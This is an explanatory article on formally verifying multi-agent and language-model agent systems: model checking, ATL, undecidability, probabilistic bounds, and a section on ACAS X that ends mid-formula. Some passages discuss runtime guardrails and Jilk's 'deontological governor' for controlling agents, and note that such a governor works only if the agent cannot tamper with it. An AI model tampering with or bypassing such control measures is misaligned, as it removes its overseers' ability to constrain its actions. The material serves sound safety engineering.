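# Verifying Multi-Agent AI Systems: Certainty About Simplified Models or Probability About Real Agents

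## What it means to verify a system of many agents

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It is established in aerospace, defence and cybersecurity. An agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions, and a multi-agent system is two or more agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Examples include aircraft avoiding each other, lorries driving in convoy, and trading programs on one exchange. Many newer systems use language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the next action, usually a call to a tool, such as a payment service, or a message to another agent.

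Researchers disagree about how much can be proved about such systems. A common claim is that engineers must either prove something about agents so simplified that they no longer resemble the real ones, or keep the real agents and settle for a probability that they behave correctly. Koohestani (2025) favors the second option in *AgentGuard*, a proposal for monitoring agents while they run, arguing that traditional verification is inadequate for agents this unpredictable and that engineers should ask how probable a failure is instead of whether one can happen. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) contrast older multi-agent systems, which followed predefined protocols and behaved deterministically, with language-model agents, which do not. They also report the view that verifying a whole system of such agents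 is impractical, and respond with methods that check selected steps of the agents' reasoning.

Researchers in formal verification also criticize simplification. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) calls agents without memory an "oversimplification" and agents with unlimited memory an "impracticality". When agents see only part of the system, unlimited memory makes some questions undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer them. The paper uses bounded memory instead, which suggests that there is something between the two options. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirement and useful. This finding is weaker than the claim, because it leaves open which of these properties an approach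 can combine.

### States, steps and specifications

Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. He adds that modern agents often communicate in free-form text, whereas older software used rigid interfaces. A proof that assumes a fixed list of permitted messages therefore describes the older software almost literally but simplifies agents that write to each other in English.

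Proofs apply to a formal model, a mathematical description of the system. Its basic unit is the state, a complete description of every agent's memory and the shared environment at one moment. A transition is a step from one state to the next, and a run is a sequence of transitions from the starting state. A specification is a precise statement of what the runs must or must not look like. Safety properties forbid a bad event, as in "no payment goes out without approval". Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, as in "every approved order is eventually paid". Engineers usually want both, because a system that never pays anyone still satisfies the safety property.

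Model checking examines every reachable state of a formal model to decide whether a specification holds. If it fails, a model checker typically returns a counterexample, a run that ends in the violation. The alternative is to write a proof by hand or with a computer's help, without visiting the states one at a time.

Verification checks a system only against its specification, and writing a specification is harder than it looks. Dantas and colleagues report one benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. If a requirement is mistranslated, even a flawless proof gives very little assurance that the system does what was intended.

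### A purchase and an approval

For example, a small system might have a purchasing agent, an approving agent and a ledger. The purchasing agent enters an order for 100 dollars in the ledger. The approving agent reads the amount, considers it and marks the order as approved. The purchasing agent can then trigger payment. If the order is marked as approved, the payment step sends whatever amount the ledger holds. The specification allows a payment only if the approving agent approved that exact amount.

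To keep the list of states short, suppose the amount is either 100 or 900, and the approving agent accepts 100 and refuses 900. The purchasing agent may change the amount at any time before payment. A state consists of the amount on the ledger, which of three stages the approving agent has reached, and whether money has gone out. There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the system can reach eight of them.

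| State | Ledger | Approving agent | Payment | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 100 | has not accepted an amount for review | none | read → 3; change → 2 |
| 2 | 900 | has not accepted an amount for review | none | read and refuse → 2; change → 1 |
| 3 | 100 | considering 100 | none | approve → 5; change → 4 |
| 4 | 900 | considering 100 | none | approve → 6; change → 3 |
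| 5 | 100 | has approved 100 | none | pay → 7; change → 6 |
| 6 | 900 | has approved 100 | none | pay → 8; change → 5 |
| 7 | 100 | has approved 100 | 100 sent | none |
| 8 | 900 | has approved 100 | 900 sent | none (violation) |

The bad run goes 1, 3, 5, 6, 8. The approving agent reads 100 and approves it, the purchasing agent changes the amount to 900, and the payment step finds the mark and sends 900. Each agent follows its own rules throughout. The failure comes from the interleaving, the order in which the two agents' steps occur, so a tester who always runs the steps in the expected order would never see it.

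A second bad run of the same length goes 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, with the amount changing while the approving agent is still considering it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls this pattern stale generation. One agent reads a value, another changes it, and the first then commits work based on the old value. Language-model agents are especially prone to this because the model takes seconds to minutes to write its output between reading and committing. Using a model checker, Khan found a five-state counterexample with two agents and one shared cell. Locking the ledger while the approving agent deliberates would remove the run through state 4, but not the run in which the amount changes after approval. A system could therefore be proven free of stale generation and still violate the specification.

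The repair is to store the approved amount beside the mark and let the payment step go through only if that amount equals the one on the ledger. State 6 then has no payment step, state 8 becomes unreachable, and the specification holds on every run. (The liveness property still fails. The purchasing agent can switch between 100 and 900 forever, and the order never gets paid.)

This proof depends on the program comparing and paying in one indivisible step. If the program compares first and pays a moment later, the purchasing agent can make its change in between. Khan's formal model makes the same distinction. It assumes that an agent's writes to the shared store all take effect at once, but it does not assume this for emails and payments, which cannot be recalled once sent.

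### Three meanings of "deterministic"

The claim is persuasive partly because "deterministic" has three meanings, none of which implies the others. It can describe an agent that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, a formal model in which each combination of state and action leads to exactly one next state, or a guarantee that holds on every run.

Language-model agents are usually not repeatable, because the program draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Operators can turn off the random draw, but Khan notes that the output is still not fully repeatable.

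A nondeterministic choice in a formal model, by contrast, assigns no probabilities to its options, not even equal ones. State 5 above has two possible next steps, pay and change, and the model checker follows both. The word "random" is sometimes used loosely for this kind of choice. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes verifying an agent's decisions amid "random environmental interactions" but leaves a refined probabilistic analysis of them to later work, so its "random" seems closer to nondeterministic than to probabilistic.

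One formal model can include both chance and choices that have no assigned probability. Berthon and colleagues give the example of two companies on a river, each of which either treats its wastewater or discharges it raw. If the water quality is normal, it always falls to low when both discharge and always rises when both treat. When only one treats, it rises or falls with a probability of 0.5 each. So if the first company treats, the probability of low water quality at the next step is 0 if the second also treats and 0.5 if it discharges. The model assigns no probability to the second company's decision, so the analysis yields a range from 0 to 0.5, and a cautious analyst reports 0.5.

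For games in which two players take turns, *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* writes the same idea as a formula. Let x(s, k) be the highest probability with which player 1 can force the system from state s into a goal state within k steps, whatever player 2 does. It is 1 if s is a goal state and 0 if s is not one and no steps remain. Otherwise:

- where player 1 moves, x(s, k) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, k − 1)
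- where player 2 moves, x(s, k) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, k − 1)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The formula averages over the random outcomes of each action, then takes the best or worst case over the available actions.

A deterministic guarantee does not require agents to behave repeatably or the probabilities of their actions to be known. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes the surroundings of a language-model agent as a set of states, with a function δ that gives the next state for each action. It places a barrier in front of the agent that rejects any action whose resulting state would be unsafe. If the starting state is safe, then by induction every state on every run is safe, because the barrier allows only actions that lead to safe states. This holds even if the agent chooses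 its actions at random. The proof assumes that δ predicts the next state correctly and that no action bypasses the barrier. The first assumption is hard to meet with several agents, because another agent can change the state between the check and the action, as the purchasing agent did.

A neural network with frozen weights and random sampling turned off, running on hardware that reproduces its arithmetic exactly, is a fixed function. It always returns the same verdict on the same invoice, but an engineer can't infer from that verdict how it would judge the invoice with one word changed. To guarantee something about all invoices, the engineer would have to try every one or prove a theorem about the function. Hu and colleagues list three obstacles to formal verification of language models, and repeatability removes only the random behaviour, leaving the number of parameters and the lack of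 interpretability.

The same slip occurs with tests. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) correctly observes that agents reviewing one another's work give only probabilistic assurance, and that high-stakes settings need deterministic guarantees. It lists unit tests that an agent writes alongside its code as one way to get such guarantees. Such tests are repeatable, but a pass covers only the inputs they include.

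Probabilistic verification can also be rigorous. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a policy, and the bounds hold however the individual errors are correlated. Suppose a leak happens only if two detectors both miss it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of missing. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is 1 in 10,000. If both detectors tend to fail on the same documents, the chance can be as high as 1 in 100, so a sound method has to report 1 in 100 as its upper bound.

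### Leaving detail out

Every formal model is an abstraction: it leaves out detail. What that costs depends on the direction of the error.

A formal model may allow all of the real system's behaviour and more, which is called over-approximation. If none of the model's runs violates a safety property, none of the real runs does, so the proof is sound. But the extra runs can cause false alarms. In the purchasing example, the formal model lets the amount change at any moment. If the real software freezes an order once the approving agent has read it, the counterexample describes something that cannot happen, and an engineer has to spend time finding that out.

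An under-approximation, by contrast, is a formal model that allows less than the real system does. Suppose an analyst assumes that the purchasing agent sets the amount once, at the start. States 1, 3, 5 and 7 remain, and the model checker reports success. In the real system, a supplier then emails a revised quote, the agent updates the order after approval, and the money is paid. A successful check of such a model can therefore be misleading, but any counterexample it produces is genuine, provided the real system can perform every run in the model.

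Khan describes one check that can raise false alarms and another that can miss failures. The first looks for a failure in the catalogue that occurs when the system cancels an operation but leaves in force another that relied on it. Logs that do not record cancellations cannot show this directly, so the detector flags every read of a value that no surviving operation wrote. It catches every failure of this kind that leaves a surviving reader in the log, but it also flags harmless reads of values that were there from the start. The second check, a search with three agents, covered more than 150 million states in ten minutes and found no violation, but it did not finish. Khan calls this bounded confidence, not proof. A failure that occurs with two agents can also occur with three, since the third can sit idle, but three agents may still fail in ways that two cannot.

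Some checks don't require a description of an agent's physical surroundings. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, for example, checks that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Leaving out the surroundings makes the check far simpler, and the result holds wherever the agent operates. However, an agent that passes can still act unsafely if its beliefs are wrong. It could fly into a hill because a broken sensor led it to believe the air ahead was clear.

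### Counting the states

Researchers usually leave detail out of a model because the number of possible joint states is the product of the agents' individual state counts, a problem known as state explosion. Ten agents with 100 local states each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. Khan's largest exhaustive search, with two agents, one shared cell and three operations, covered 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds, or about 246,000 a second. At that rate, 10²⁰ states would take about 13 million years. Checking the ten agents separately would involve only 1,000 states, but Schroeder de Witt points out that individually safe components can combine into an unsafe system.

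Language-model agents have far more possible states. An agent's next action depends on its context, the text the language model receives as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, a single agent has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, possible contexts. No computer, however fast, could search them all.

There are too many cases to enumerate, but a proof doesn't have to enumerate them. In the repaired purchasing system, the specification holds for any amount and for contexts of any length, because only one kind of step sends money, and that step compares the two amounts first. The proof relies only on that step and places no restriction on what the agents write, so each agent may do anything its interface permits. This is the most extreme form of over-approximation. Khan's machine-checked proofs work in a similar way. The paper describes each call to a language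 model as deterministic, but the proofs allow any written values, so they also hold for random agents. Khan needs determinism only to infer from an alarm that the agent would have acted differently had it seen the fresh value.

The method cannot prove a specification that depends on an agent's judgement. The extreme over-approximation allows the approving agent to do anything, so checking "The approving agent never approves a forged invoice" immediately returns a counterexample, from which the engineer learns nothing. To prove the specification, the engineer would have to restrict what the approving agent does in the formal model, and would then need reason to believe that the real language model stays within that restriction.

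## Checking what a group of agents can achieve

The question in the purchasing example was whether a forbidden payment could occur on any run. Engineers often also want to know whether some agents in a group can bring about a result however the rest behave. For example, they may want to know whether the approving agent, acting alone, can ensure that no unapproved amount is paid. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, is a language for writing such questions precisely enough for an algorithm to answer them.

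### Coalitions and strategies

An ATL formula describes a concurrent game structure, a formal model with a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, and labels on each state for the basic facts that hold there, such as "paid". In every state, each agent has at least one action available. All agents choose at once, and a transition function gives the next state for each combination of choices. A strategy is a rule that determines an agent's action in every situation it may face.

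The distinctive operator is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a group of agents, or coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ holds in a state if the members of A have strategies that make φ true on every run that can follow, whatever the other agents do. Inside φ, X means "in the next state", G "now and always", F "now or at some later time", and U "until". *STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G¬fatality for a self-driving taxi, which means "the taxi can drive in a way that ensures nobody is ever killed, whatever anyone else does".

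Whether a goal can be guaranteed depends on the coalition. Suppose the approving agent in the purchasing system before its repair can also wait. Let "overpaid" label state 8, in which 900 dollars went out on an approval of 100. With an empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬overpaid is the ordinary safety property that no run reaches state 8, and it is false. But ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩G¬overpaid is true, because the approving agent can wait forever, although then nothing gets bought. The formula ⟨⟨approver⟩⟩F paid is false, since the purchasing agent might never trigger a payment, while ⟨⟨approver, purchaser⟩⟩F paid is true.

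An algorithm can check the second formula by starting with the set of states that are not overpaid, here states 1 to 7. It deletes any state in which the approving agent has no action that keeps the system inside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. The algorithm deletes state 6 first, because the purchasing agent can pay out 900 there. It deletes state 5 next, because the purchasing agent can change the amount and so reach state 6. In every remaining state, the approving agent can keep the system inside the set by waiting. The starting state is one of these, so the formula holds. When every agent sees the whole state, the running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula.

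A true formula establishes that a winning strategy exists, but the deployed agents may follow a different one. A taxi for which ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G¬fatality holds can still kill someone if its software drives badly. The result is much stronger for agents outside the coalition, because it allows them to take any action on their list for any reason. A proof of ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F breach therefore applies whether the attacker is a person, a script or a language model, provided the formal model lists every move the attacker can make.

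### What MCMAS needs to know about an agent

MCMAS, an open-source model checker by Alessio Lomuscio, Hongyang Qu and Franco Raimondi, evaluates ATL formulas automatically. Its input converts naturally into a representation that He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, set out in full. For each agent, the user supplies:

- private true-or-false variables and their possible starting values
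- the variables of the shared environment that the agent can observe
- a finite list of actions
- a protocol, which is a formula stating which actions the agent may take given what it stores and observes
- a rule for how the private variables change after each joint action

The environment has variables and a transition rule of its own.

This description leaves out how an agent chooses among the actions its protocol permits. It can't represent the wording of a prompt, the weights of a neural network or the probability of a choice. It would represent a language-model approving agent as only a couple of variables for its stage of work and a few actions such as "read", "approve" and "wait".

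The loss doesn't matter if the specification holds whichever permitted action the agent picks. But some specifications depend on the agent's judgement, such as never approving a forged invoice. To verify that one, the user would have to add a variable for forgery, let the agent observe it, and write a protocol that forbids approval whenever the variable is true, which in effect assumes that the agent recognizes forgeries.

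### What the agents see and remember

Agents rarely see everything. In the imperfect-information version of ATL, an agent's strategy must choose the same action in all states that look identical to that agent. For example, a bridge player who doesn't know where the queen is can't plan to play one card if it is on her left and another if it is on her right. Under the usual interpretation, the coalition's strategy must also succeed from every state that its members cannot rule out, so a strategy that depends on a lucky guess does not count.

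Memory matters too. A memoryless strategy depends only on what the agent observes now, while a perfect-recall strategy depends on everything it has observed so far. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) has a table of the computational complexity of model checking in all four cases. The table also covers ATL*, an extension that allows richer goals, such as visiting two places again and again.

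| Agents observe | Agents remember | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state | nothing | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| the whole state | the entire past | polynomial time | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| part of the state | nothing | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| part of the state | the entire past | undecidable | undecidable |

PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and 2EXPTIME contains those it can solve in time that is an exponential of an exponential. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems a polynomial-time algorithm could solve with access to a perfect solver for NP problems. Solutions to NP problems are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, not always easy to find.

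Memory makes no difference to ATL when agents see the whole state, because the current state contains all the information they need to reach a goal or avoid a danger. The backward algorithm doesn't work when agents see only part of the state. An agent's action must then be right in every state that looks the same to it, so the algorithm can't decide state by state and may have to search whole strategies. An agent with 20 distinguishable observations and three actions has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, memoryless strategies.

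"Polynomial" in the table means polynomial in the number of states. MCMAS users describe a system with variables, and 40 true-or-false variables can describe about 1.1 trillion states. Checking ATL with full observation is EXP-complete in the length of that description, which rules out a polynomial algorithm. For memoryless agents with partial observation, He et al. prove that the complexity rises from Δ₂ᵖ to P^NEXP, a far larger class, correcting an earlier result that had placed it lower.

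Tools have nonetheless advanced. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first implementation for all of ATL* on infinite runs. It turns the temporal goal into an automaton, combines it with the agents' game structure, and solves the result as a game between the coalition and everyone else. The tests include a cybersecurity scenario with an attacker and several defenders. The tool assumes that every agent sees the whole state, although real attackers and defenders see only part of it.

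### A computer hidden in a three-agent game

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman stated that the fourth case is undecidable, crediting an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof uses Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will halt.

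The proof converts any Turing machine into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can keep the game out of an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. In ATL, the formula for this ability is ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok. An algorithm that could evaluate this formula in every such game would therefore solve the halting problem.

A single state of a finite game cannot hold an unlimited tape, so Dima and Ţiplea spread the tape across the possible runs. Each series of choices by agent 3 leads to a run that represents either one cell of the tape or the separator between two neighbouring cells. A state records the symbol in its cell and whether the machine's reading head is there. Reading the whole tape at one moment therefore requires combining the states of all the possible runs at that moment.

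Only one of these runs takes place, yet agents 1 and 2 have to act as if they were keeping all of them consistent. What forces them to is their limited sight. Agent 1 cannot tell the run for cell 5 from the run for the separator on its right. Agent 2 cannot tell the run for that separator from the run for cell 6. Suppose the head is on cell 5, and the machine's rule is to write a symbol and move right:

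1. In the run for cell 5, agent 1 must take the action that names this rule. Anything else leads to the error state.
2. In the separator's run, agent 1 has observed exactly the same things, so it takes the same action. The separator's state now records that the head is passing through.
3. One step later, agent 2 must name the same rule in the separator's run to avoid the error state.
4. Agent 2 cannot distinguish this from the run for cell 6, so it acts the same way there, and the state for cell 6 now records the head.

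So two steps of the game carry out one step of the machine. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, no rule applies, and the agents cannot avoid the error state. If it never halts, agents that remember how long they have been playing can work out what the machine is doing and always name the right rule.

The goal here is a simple safety property and the agents' strategies are easy to compute, so the difficulty comes from the two agents' different partial views and from having to determine whether any successful strategy exists. If the environment is finite and an engineer has already written the agents as programs with finite memory, checking whether those programs avoid the error state is ordinary model checking and is decidable.

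### Decidable cases and their price

One way around the result is to limit memory. Vester gives each agent in the coalition a machine with at most k memory states, which it updates after each observation. An algorithm can guess these machines and then check the finite system they produce, so the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, the same as with no memory. However, the limit rules out some successful strategies. An agent that must wait for nine rounds and act in the tenth, while seeing the same thing every time, needs ten memory states. If k is 9, the algorithm finds no strategy, even though one exists.

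Such an answer is dangerous if the coalition consists of attackers, because an attack may exist that needs one more memory state than the analyst allowed. Putting the defenders in the coalition is safer, because a positive answer then supplies a strategy that works even against opponents with unlimited memory. Leaving k open does not help, since Vester shows that with three or more agents the problem becomes undecidable again if strategies may use any finite amount of memory. A language-model agent has limited memory because its context has a maximum length, but there are 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, so the limit is useless unless the formal model compresses them into a few memory states.

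*Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) shows that the problem is also decidable, even with unlimited memory, if the agents can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as those below it. More generally, the paper proves that model checking ATL* is decidable for any class of systems whose underlying games an algorithm can solve, provided each system stays in the class when play starts from a later position. The procedure evaluates the innermost coalition operators first, marks the states where they hold, and works outwards. Combined with earlier results on games, the theorem also covers systems in which the ranking changes during play or briefly disappears.

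This condition rules out the Turing machine construction, in which agents 1 and 2 each observe something the other does not. It also rules out many ordinary teams, such as one in which only the purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails and only the approving agent reads the audit file.

Teams could also pool what they see. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) treats a coalition as if a virtual supervisor received all its members' observations and told each of them what to do next. This makes the model-checking problem decidable with perfect recall. But a real team can carry out the supervisor's strategy only if observations and instructions always arrive in time. Drones that lose radio contact, or software agents that work from an old copy of a file, don't meet that condition.

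### Bridge hands and coerced voters

Another option is to keep the original question and accept that the algorithm will sometimes return no verdict. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) replaces each formula with two that are easier to check. The upper bound is true if the coalition could succeed when its members see the whole state. If it is false, they certainly can't succeed with less information. The lower bound is true if a strategy can be built in pieces, each of which works from every state in a group that the coalition may be unable to tell apart. Any strategy built this way is genuine, but the method misses some strategies that exist. The answer is certain if the two bounds agree and inconclusive if they differ.

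They tested the method on the closing stage of bridge, where the declarer must win more than half of the remaining tricks without seeing the opponents' cards. For comparison, they ran the exact problem in MCMAS with a 48-hour limit.

| Cards per player | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact answer from MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.0001 s | 0.00007 s | 0.14 s |
| 2 | 310 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 2.42 hours |
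| 3 | 12,626 | 0.16 s | 0.05 s | none in 48 hours |
| 4 | 534,722 | 172 s | 2.6 s | none in 48 hours |
| 5 | 2,443,467 | 76 hours | 1,929 s | none in 48 hours |

The times exclude generating the states for the two bounds, which took about 44 minutes in the largest case. Most rows average 20 random deals, but the five-card row covers only one. The bounds agreed on every deal. They agreed less often when the researchers made the declarer absent-minded, so that she did not see the cards on the table until the end of each trick. With three cards per player and 51,865 states, 80 per cent of deals in this version received a definite answer. The researchers also checked selected hands and found that the gap between the bounds grows once the deck exceeds 20 cards. Full bridge uses 52 cards, or 13 per player.

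Their voting experiment shows that verification time depends on more than the number of states. A coercer threatens to punish voters who can't prove they chose a particular candidate. With three voters and 3,375 states, MCMAS ran up against a 48-hour limit without finding a strategy for the coercer to enforce this threat, although one exists. With four voters and 50,625 states, it took 0.12 seconds to determine that a voter has no strategy for avoiding both the demanded vote and the punishment.

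The comparison is somewhat unfair to MCMAS, which is mainly meant for checking agents' knowledge and their strategies under full observation. The approximations ran as unoptimized Python on a desktop computer, so better engineering could improve both approaches. Still, Kurpiewski and colleagues wrote five years later that checking voting procedures in practice was not yet feasible, and that state explosion made it impossible to verify "anything but toy models". Their tool skips redundant orderings of independent actions.

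A newer approach, described in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), has a language model propose a strategy and a model checker accept or reject it. A bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof. One reported case with six states takes about 70 seconds, so the approach has not yet allowed researchers to check larger systems.

### Probabilities estimated from data

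Probabilistic ATL adds a probability threshold to the coalition operator. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥0.8 φ means that coalition C has a strategy that makes φ true with probability at least 0.8, whatever the other agents do. Ordinary model checking treats the transition probabilities as exact, although engineers usually estimate them from data. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon and colleagues ask whether a formula holds for every set of transition probabilities within a stated distance of the estimates.

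In their river example, a company that treats its wastewater when water quality is normal can guarantee a 0.5 chance of high quality at the next step, whatever the other company does. If every probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, it can guarantee only 0.45, so the formula requiring 0.5 fails. The two companies together can still guarantee 0.95.

Errors in different probabilities may also be linked. Suppose that, when one company treats its water, the quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x and then stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is unknown but between 0 and 0.25. The chance of high quality after two steps is (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is always at least 0.375. An analyst who ignored the link and gave each probability its own worst value would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is a valid lower bound but needlessly pessimistic.

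Agents in this framework have bounded memory in the form of a small automaton, which is more flexible than storing the last few observations. For example, an agent needs only two memory states to remember whether it once saw a red or a blue signal, however long ago, but no fixed window of recent observations is long enough. With deterministic strategies for the coalition, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. This holds both when each probability has its own margin of error and when a fixed number of unknowns, such as x, link the probabilities. With an unlimited number of unknowns, the upper bound on complexity is much higher. Berthon and colleagues report no implementation and consider it too early to build one for multi-agent systems.

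Engineers still have to justify the margin of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, they need about 740 independent observations of a transition to estimate its probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. In a system with thousands of transitions, they need more observations of each one to have the same confidence that all the margins hold at once. If the agent's behaviour changes, for instance because its supplier updates the language model, the old observations may no longer apply. The proof covers every probability inside the margin, but the evidence that the real system's probabilities lie there is only statistical.

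### Jilk's argument about agents in general

All these methods start from a finite formal model. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) considers agents of any kind and argues that no automated procedure can determine whether they conform to a standard of behaviour.

In Jilk's formalism, an agent alternates between acting and receiving an input. Its policy is a program that takes the whole history of inputs and actions and returns the next action. A standard is a set of acceptable histories. It must exclude some histories, and an agent with an acceptable history must always have at least one acceptable action available. An agent conforms to the standard if it never turns an acceptable history into an unacceptable one.

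He then applies Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Some agents conform to the standard and others don't, so no algorithm can correctly decide conformity for every agent.

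For example, we can build a purchasing agent around any computer program M. At its nth action, the agent simulates the first n steps of M. If M has halted by then, the agent sends an unapproved payment, and otherwise it waits. The agent conforms exactly when M never halts, so a checker that gave the right answer for every such agent would solve the halting problem.

The theorem is correct, but it also applies to accounting software, and engineers do verify particular programs. Engineers don't need an algorithm that works for every possible agent, because they choose which agents to build. Jilk accepts that a proof for a particular agent remains possible, and gives an agent that never acts as an easy case. He expects proofs for general intelligence to take a lot of work, since developers would have to redo them after each code change and allow for everything the agent might learn.

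Restricting the class of agents can remove the barrier of undecidability. An algorithm can always decide whether a finite-state agent conforms to a finite-state standard. Every physical computer has finitely many states, but a language-model agent has so many that this fact is of little practical use. Useful restrictions keep the relevant part of the system small, for example by limiting it to a single payment step that compares two amounts.

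Rice's theorem excludes only checkers that always answer and are always right, so a checker can also avoid it by accepting an agent only when it finds a proof and otherwise returning "unknown". The paired bounds for bridge work this way. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) uses the same technique, and its bounds agreed in every experiment. The checker would usually return "unknown" for the purchasing agent built around M, but rejecting that agent would be no real loss. A checker that rejects every agent is also sound, so a checker's value depends on how many useful agents it accepts. That number depends on the agents and the checker, not on computability.

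Jilk describes a device that uses this freedom. His "deontological governor" receives the agent's history and its next proposed action, and allows the action only if it meets the standard. Developers could prove the governor correct once and leave it in place while the agent learns or changes. For this to work, an algorithm must be able to apply the standard, and the standard must forbid the agent from tampering with the governor.

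His argument is stronger about the world than about programs. One difficulty is agents that create other agents. A standard that permits an agent to create only successors that will also conform is undecidable, because applying it requires answering the original question about each successor. Developers could require every successor to run behind the same governor, but then each successor would need the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the original agent.

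The larger difficulty is that the standard applies to the symbols an agent sends out, while people care about the consequences. Jilk uses the example of the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden ways to kill will always be incomplete, and a ban on causing a death depends on what counts as a cause. Developers would need a model of the physical world and the people in it to connect actions with outcomes, and existing models predict both imperfectly.

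For the same reason, Jilk criticizes designs that verify only the component that makes high-level decisions. He imagines an inner component whose only possible outputs are "good" and "bad". Its developers can easily prove that it always outputs "good", even while the rest of the agent does something terrible. Real designs are less trivial, and Jilk allows that they can be useful in narrow, regulated domains. But their proofs only cover what the agent intends, and an agent with good intentions can still cause harm, as when the aircraft in the previous section flew into a hill because of a misleading sensor reading.

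Jilk concludes that researchers should stop speaking of certainty about the outcomes of general artificial intelligence. Rice's theorem does not establish this, since it does not rule out a checker that may answer "unknown". The argument about consequences gives the conclusion much more support, and it applies to narrow systems as well. For example, a proof of ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G¬fatality does not cover an icy bend if no variable in the formal model represents the condition of the road.

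## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X and ACAS Xu

Aircraft are easier to model than road traffic because a few equations describe how they climb and turn. Researchers have proved theorems about the software that keeps aircraft apart and have used millions of simulated encounters to estimate how often it fails. Collision avoidance is therefore a good case for comparing the two kinds of guarantee.

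Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the collision rate for jet transports at one per 100 million flight hours. But TCAS relies on fixed assumptions about how pilots will respond, and pilots sometimes respond differently. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told a pilot to climb while an air traffic controller told him to descend. He descended and hit an aircraft whose pilot was following a TCAS instruction to descend. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, treats the pilot's response as uncertain.

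### From probabilities to a table of advisories

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the design, which they helped develop at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It starts from a Markov decision process, a formal model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. A state records the positions and velocities of the pilot's own aircraft and one other, called the intruder. The actions are advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not descend", plus the option of giving no alert. A near collision has a large cost and an advisory a small one, with extra costs for reversing or strengthening an advisory. If C(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, then

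C(s) = min over actions a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · C(s′)]

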